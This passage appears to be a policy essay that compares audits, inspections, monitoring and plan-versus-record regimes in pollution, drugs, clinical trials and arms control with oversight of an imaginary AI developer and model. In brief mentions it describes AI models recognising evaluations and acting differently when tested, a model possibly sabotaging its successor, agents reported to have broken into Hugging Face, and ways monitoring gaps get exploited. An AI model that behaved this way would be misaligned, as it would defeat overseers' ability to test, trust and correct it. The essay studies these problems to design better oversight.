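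Those repeat checks would be less of a threat to AI auditors, because there are few developers to audit. In Gujarat, an audit team could have 15 clients. If it faked every report and each client had a 20% chance of a repeat check, the team had a 96% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor with two clients would have a 36% chance, and the overseer would have to check each client 80% of the time to raise that to 96%. The second team also needs something it can remeasure. It could count missing approvals in Fenwick's access log or rerun a segment of Teasel's training, but two honest teams could disagree about whether Teasel would sabotage its successor.

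Even an auditor that a company didn't choose can come to depend on that company. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities whose air monitors are run by outside companies that the cities didn't select. Cities gave these companies other contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time of the deals. The reform that brought in the outside companies led cities to award such contracts where their leaders were young enough for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older. An overseer that assigned auditors to AI developers would therefore also need to stop those auditors from selling the developers other services.

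### Inspections by chance and by judgement

Random assignment worked well for choosing auditors but poorly for choosing which factories to inspect. In an experiment with the same regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had already been concentrating its visits on likely offenders. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each factory polluted.

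Random inspections have made some American workplaces safer. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that were inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales.

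One likely reason for the difference is that some safety measures last longer than others. A company has little reason to remove a guard once it has been fitted to a dangerous machine, but pollution controls cost money every day they run. An AI inspection would probably have a more lasting effect on problems that can be fixed once, such as an open internet connection in a test environment, than on rules that need daily attention, such as who may use an early version of Teasel.

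American workplace inspectors could also prevent more injuries by choosing their targets better. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reports that federal inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the following five years. It estimates that sending inspectors where they would do the most good could prevent 66% more, at no extra cost. The estimate was possible because officials had assigned some inspections at random, which showed what inspections achieved in different kinds of workplace. An AI overseer might likewise choose most of its checks by judgement and a few at random, partly to test that judgement.

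The number of reported injuries can be a misleading measure of safety. After an inspection, a company may start recording minor accidents it used to ignore, so its total could rise even though fewer people are getting hurt. Compensation costs are harder to distort because they reflect money actually paid. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as injury counts, since a developer that never searches its transcripts can report none.

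### Days when nobody is measuring

Under the Clean Air Act, American counties must keep fine soot and dust in the air below national limits. To save money, many monitoring stations measure them only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution around 1,193 such stations on the other five days.

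Pollution was 1.6% higher on the unmeasured days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap near stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a station closed, so the weather and the working week are unlikely to explain it.

Local governments, which face penalties if their county breaks the limits, seem to have been involved. They were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the stations were measuring. The warnings probably reduced pollution for the day, but they made the official record show cleaner air than people usually breathed.

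Measuring more often removes much of the opportunity to exploit the schedule. Near stations that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Daily measurement cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, according to EPA figures from 1993. Random dates would also have reduced the opportunity, but would have been harder to administer.

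An AI developer that knows when an auditor will arrive can tidy up beforehand. Logs that run all year are better, provided they have no gaps at times that suit the developer. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for suspicious gaps in the records of more than 1,300 American air monitors by comparing the times when monitors were off with the days on which local officials had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern. An auditor could similarly check whether Fenwick's logs tend to have gaps in the weeks when tests go badly.

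### Continuous monitors in Surat

Continuous records don't change behaviour unless somebody can act on them. Gujarat's regulator had large coal-burning factories in Surat install devices that continuously measured the soot and dust from their chimneys. In a randomised trial, the devices alone had no effect on emissions. Officials could use the readings to decide where to send inspectors, but could legally punish a factory only on the basis of a sample taken in person.

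Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, then tested a permit market based on the readings. They randomly assigned 162 of 318 factories to the market, where each factory needed a permit for every kilogram it emitted. The regulator limited the total number of permits, and factories could trade them. The other 156 factories also had to install the devices but stayed under the old rules.

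Two of the market's rules would suit AI logs particularly well:

- **Automatic fines.** Every factory paid a deposit at the start. If it emitted more than its permits allowed, the regulator deducted a fine of twice the maximum permit price for each extra kilogram.
- **A penalty for missing data.** When a device sent no readings, the regulator filled the gap with an estimate, which became harsher the more data was missing. A factory therefore had nothing to gain from switching its device off.

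The regulator enforced the rules from the start. After the first period, it ordered one factory to close for not paying its deposit. The factory reopened two weeks later, after paying a penalty of more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

Factories in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only about two-thirds had met the old pollution standard before the trial. They emitted 20% to 30% less than the other factories. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market also cut the cost of controlling the same amount of pollution by 11%.

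The two compliance rates measure different things. The 99% also includes extra permits that the regulator gave to factories whose estimated emissions were high because a COVID lockdown had shut them. Without those permits, the rate is 97%. Some of the fall in emissions also came from the regulator tightening the overall limit. The trial is still strong evidence that records work better with predictable penalties.

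An overseer could adapt the rule on missing data to computing. Fenwick's imaginary register for the year left 27 million chip-hours unexplained. If the overseer counted those hours as undeclared training unless Fenwick could show otherwise, Fenwick would have good reason to keep complete records.

In China, monitoring worked without a market. Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time air monitors led officials to take more action against local companies and to choose their targets better, and that pollution fell. In Surat, by contrast, the law had kept officials from using monitor readings as evidence.

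Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what AI models do after training, and judged that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't especially skilled. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself. Penalties like those in Surat might get a company to cooperate, but they would do little to stop a state or someone who stole the model.

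### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Frequent measurement doesn't help if the product can detect when it is being measured. In 2008 Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test from clues such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

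Road tests revealed Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions, which regulators had not discovered from the company's records or their own tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean, and paid engineers at West Virginia University to test some in the United States. The engineers measured emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars through cities, over hills and along motorways. In May 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests.

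Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. By then it had sold about 11 million cars worldwide with the deceptive software. The deception went undiscovered for seven years, and regulators needed 16 months to get an explanation even after they had the road measurements.

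AI models that recognise an evaluation create the same problem, although nobody has to program them to behave differently during it. An overseer would therefore want records of a model's ordinary work as well as its test results, and someone other than the developer to compare them. The power to withhold approval also mattered in the Volkswagen case, because it gave the company a reason to stop stalling.

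### Drugs after approval

Drug regulators keep looking for harm after approval because even a good trial is too small to find rare side effects. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one such case. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will be harmed, but somebody still has to connect those cases to the drug.

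Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a serious safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or another official safety alert. For half of those 71 drugs, the first such action came more than 4.2 years after approval. Approving them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since most stayed on sale with better warnings.

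Reporting side effects is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients in the United States, and most never do it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from several countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. With so many reports missing, it is hard to tell whether a rise means more harm or just more publicity.

Voluntary reports are weakest when a drug causes a problem that is already common. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, but a doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack usually had no reason to suspect the drug. In a 2000 trial, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found about twice the risk of heart attacks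 and strokes compared with a placebo. By then about 80 million people had taken it.

The FDA has since built Sentinel, which lets it search insurance claims and medical records for such patterns without waiting for a complaint. Searching AI transcripts has the same advantage, but Sentinel also has a comparison group of patients who didn't take the drug, which an AI overseer often won't have. If cyberattacks rise after Teasel's release, it will be hard to tell how many would have happened anyway.

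### When the first failure is the catastrophe

Pollution, injuries and side effects happen often enough for officials to count them and learn from them, but a catastrophe may not give them that chance. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would, on that record alone, rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% in the same way would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

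Monitoring can still prevent a catastrophe if smaller signs come first, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, and if someone recognises them and has the authority and time to act. A thief who copied Teasel's weights might leave no sign until the copying was finished.

The delays in other fields are also far too long for AI. If Teasel had a dangerous flaw that took 4.2 years to find, Fenwick could have trained several successors by then, perhaps with Teasel's help. Automatic monitors could react within seconds and halt the work, but somebody would have to decide in advance what should trigger them.

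## Regimes that compare a declaration with a later record

A government can also combine the two regimes. The developer files a plan, keeps records as it works, and explains every difference between the plan and the records. An auditor then checks the records and the explanations.

The plan gives the auditor a fixed standard. If Fenwick wrote in February that it would pause once Teasel completed three of ten simulated network attacks, the auditor only has to check whether it paused. The records make the plan credible, because without them Fenwick could promise anything in February with little risk of anyone discovering that it did something else.

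### Registered clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked under a system like this for about 25 years. Before a trial begins, they state in a public register what they will measure and which result (the primary outcome) will decide whether the treatment worked. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, it has a 28% chance of appearing to help on at least one of 13 unrelated measures (1 − 0.975^13).

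*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

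The later trials also contain a clue about the cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate.

But the comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. The sample is small, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a move away from placebos, but every later trial was registered, so they had no unregistered trials from the same years to compare. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also first received funding before 2000, the year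 the American register opened, so many of them probably registered after they had begun, though possibly before anyone saw the results.

The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a newer review of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### What happened when somebody compared

A register is useful only if somebody compares it with the published results. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as supporters of a guideline that lets researchers change their outcomes, provided the published report discloses and explains the change.

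In 58 of the trials (87%), the researchers left out outcomes, added new ones or swapped them without saying so. They correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. The average trial contained more than five added outcomes that the researchers did not identify as new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average of 150 days. Some editors said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the same journals had published unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

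The editors had some reasonable objections. One journal pointed out that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, and that register entries are often vague or out of date. The guideline already deals with the first point by allowing disclosed changes. Goldacre and colleagues made such a change themselves when they added two measures to their own study and disclosed it. They didn't try to establish whether the undisclosed changes had led to wrong conclusions about any treatment, so the 87% measures only breaches of reporting rules.

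An AI overseer could make the same comparison with little effort, but the journals' response suggests that it would also need a duty to act on what it found. Like the journals, an overseer that had accepted a developer's plan might prefer not to publicise that the developer had not followed it.

### Chemical plants

Arms control regimes also use inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. A country must declare each plant site that handles more than a tonne of it a year.

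The country files two declarations about each site. By early November, it declares the quantities it expects the plant to make, process or consume in the coming year. By the end of March, it declares the actual quantities for the previous year. If the plant plans additional activity after the first declaration, the country must declare it at least five days before the work starts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can compare both declarations with the plant's records and equipment.

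The five-day rule would suit AI development. Fenwick could not have predicted in February that it would need a second round of post-training, but it could have given five days' notice in the summer. The notice would have reached the overseer before the work began, without delaying it.

Any member of the Convention can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, including sites that country hasn't declared, and the other country can't refuse. No country has ever used this right, even against Syria, according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later found traces of substances missing from its declaration. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.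 The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### Nuclear safeguards and North Korea's false declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines three sources of information. A country first gives it the design of each nuclear plant, so inspectors know where material should flow and where to put cameras and seals. The operator then keeps accounts of the material:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

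Finally, inspectors visit to measure the stock and check that the plant matches its design. The accounts alone aren't precise enough. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as much as 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The cameras and seals help make up for this imprecision, much as network taps might help when an overseer can't account for all of Fenwick's chip-hours.

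In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration. It stated that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site and used the plutonium itself as a clock. One form of it, plutonium-241, turns into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, after which it builds up again:

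americium ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years ÷ 14) − 1

The ratio is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two and 16% after three, so material from a single separation should show a single age. The samples showed several ages, which indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same work.

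American satellite images then revealed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, calling them military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council in April. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and froze its reactor under a deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

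The comparison exposed North Korea's false declaration within months because inspectors could take physical samples that were hard to fake, and satellites showed them where else to look. But it didn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had, and inspectors couldn't force the country to open the two sites.

Comparing declarations with records failed in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the buildings Iraq had declared and found the accounts in order, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in other buildings, some at the same site. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

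### Sealing a plan until the audit

Fenwick might object to filing its data sources and model design in February because a leak would help its rivals. It could instead publish only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the plan and reveal the plan at the audit, where the auditor would check that it matched the hash.

A simple hash could reveal the plan. If the plan is a standard form with only 1,000 likely combinations of answers, a rival can calculate the hash of each and find the match. Fenwick can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. At the audit, Fenwick reveals the number along with the plan.

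Fenwick could also cheat by sealing ten plans with different stopping conditions and revealing whichever one fitted best. Goldacre and colleagues found that one clinical trial had three conflicting lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. An overseer of AI development would therefore need to accept only one sealed plan per run, with numbered amendments, and treat a refusal to open it as a breach.

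A sealed plan provides no early warning, because nobody outside Fenwick can read it before training. Sealing suits trade secrets better than safety commitments. Fenwick could seal its data sources and design but file its tests, access rules and stopping conditions openly with the overseer.

### Proposals to register AI research

Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, lists 28 methods countries could use to verify limits on research. One is to have leading AI organisations submit their research plans to an international authority, which could screen most of them automatically. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also remove the excuse that a violation was accidental. If an organisation then did forbidden research, either the authority had misjudged its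 plan or the organisation had evaded the registration system, which would itself be a serious offence.

Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to predict what research will produce. A plan to make training cheaper, for example, may lead to a much more capable model. So he also suggests keeping records for inspectors to request, including meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and perhaps a digitally signed ledger of all the organisation's code. Companies might accept this more readily than resident auditors, but it provides weaker evidence. Inspectors could compare the records with the products a company releases. They could also test its models for improvements that its declared work doesn't explain, but forecasts of capability are so poor that the results could only prompt an investigation.

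Small experiments are the hardest to check. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips running all year use about 70,000 chip-hours. The 27 million unexplained chip-hours in Fenwick's imaginary accounts for the year would cover 385 projects of that size.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, followed by checks that the developer kept to it. They propose limits on compute instead because the science behind safety cases is still too immature. Checking that a developer follows its case would mean monitoring every copy of the model in use, which would be easier if the weights could never leave a closely watched data centre. Some claims are easy to check against a log. Fenwick states in its September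 case that it can cut off a dangerous user within an hour, so an inspector could use the log to check how long each cut-off took.

### A draft international agreement

The most detailed combination of plan, record and approval is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI. They believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to go through these steps:

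1. Before training, the country reports the run to an international technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the compute.
2. The body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make along the way.
3. One inspector from the United States and one from China, both present at the site, check that the code uses only permitted methods and give written approval. Either can refuse.
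4. During training, the developer reports each of the small changes when it makes it and hands over checkpoints on request.
5. The body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

The draft also counts unauthorised development above the limits, including any undeclared run, as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

Teasel, at 3.3 × 10^26 operations, would be 330 times the ban's limit of 10^24. At 30% of peak speed, Fenwick's data centre would reach that limit in just over nine hours, so preparing and approving a permitted run would probably take much longer than the run. The draft would also leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need 24 days to pass the reporting threshold but almost seven years to reach the ban's limit.

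Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaks of sensitive information. They also admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. Readers who consider extinction unlikely will find those losses and risks far too great. But the reporting steps don't depend on the plan's thresholds, and a government could apply those steps to much larger runs without banning anything.

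### Industry's request and the talks with China

Some companies that would have to file such plans have asked for tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the statement.

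The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the companies want neutral, government-backed checks because a company that slowed alone could fall behind less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that American companies and officials fear falling behind China in the same way. A joint slowdown could be more credible if an outsider compared declarations with records, since each company would have evidence that the others were keeping to it.

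Some supporters of slowing down thought the statement too weak. In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which endorses the statement, Nate Soares of MIRI asks how stronger oversight would solve the problem of AI that can improve itself. In September, New York State Assembly (2026) published a call from the lead authors of three state AI laws for the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves.

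The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. The presidents' Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the plans also include a channel for reporting AI incidents.

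After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An incident channel might resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information, but it would be much less intrusive than letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

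### Comparing Teasel's plan with its records

Suppose Fenwick had filed a plan with an American overseer in February and that its records for the year show the following:

| Plan | Record | Reason on file | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^26 operations | 3.6 × 10^26 | The first round of post-training disappointed | Checks that Fenwick repeated the cyberattack tests after the second round |
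| First version of the data | Second version from week six | The first contained test answers | Compares the two versions |
| Only testers use Teasel before the tests are over | Another team used it from July | None | Reports an undisclosed departure |
| Pause if three of ten attacks succeed | Four succeeded; no pause; 200 engineers got access | A director considered the risk acceptable | Reports a broken commitment |
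| Release in September | Release in October | The second round took five weeks | Nothing |

The plan makes the most difference in the fourth row. An auditor with only the records would see a test result and a director's decision, and might find both reasonable. The plan makes less difference for the July team, because an auditor could also have noticed that case from the missing approval.

By November, though, that team had been using Teasel for months. Software can check the logs every day against the parts of a plan that consist of names, chip-hours or data fingerprints. This check could have flagged the July team on its first day, even if the team's manager didn't realise that borrowing a checkpoint departed from the plan. People would still have to judge whether Fenwick had a good reason for more post-training.

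Comparing a plan with a later record doesn't work if the plan is too vague. If Fenwick had promised only "appropriate access controls", the July team would not have contradicted it. A precise promise can also be worthless if its threshold is too high. For example, Fenwick could commit to stopping if ten out of ten attacks succeeded, and never come near that limit.

Fenwick's plan and record can also match perfectly while it trains a second model elsewhere, perhaps on chips rented by a subsidiary. North Korea's samples contained physical evidence of work it hadn't declared. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a model that performs better than its declared training can explain, but this is much weaker evidence than the age of plutonium. An overseer would still need whistleblowers and a way to track chips.

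Finally, a mismatch has to carry a penalty. When four attacks succeeded, Fenwick's promise required a two-week pause, which would cost it $67 million if its chips sat idle. If Fenwick had a 25% chance of being caught hiding the result, only a penalty above about $270 million would deter it. If daily comparisons raised that chance to 90%, $75 million would be enough. The penalty should apply only to hiding a departure from the plan or breaking a safety commitment, because penalizing every difference would give Fenwick good reason to file a vaguer plan next time.
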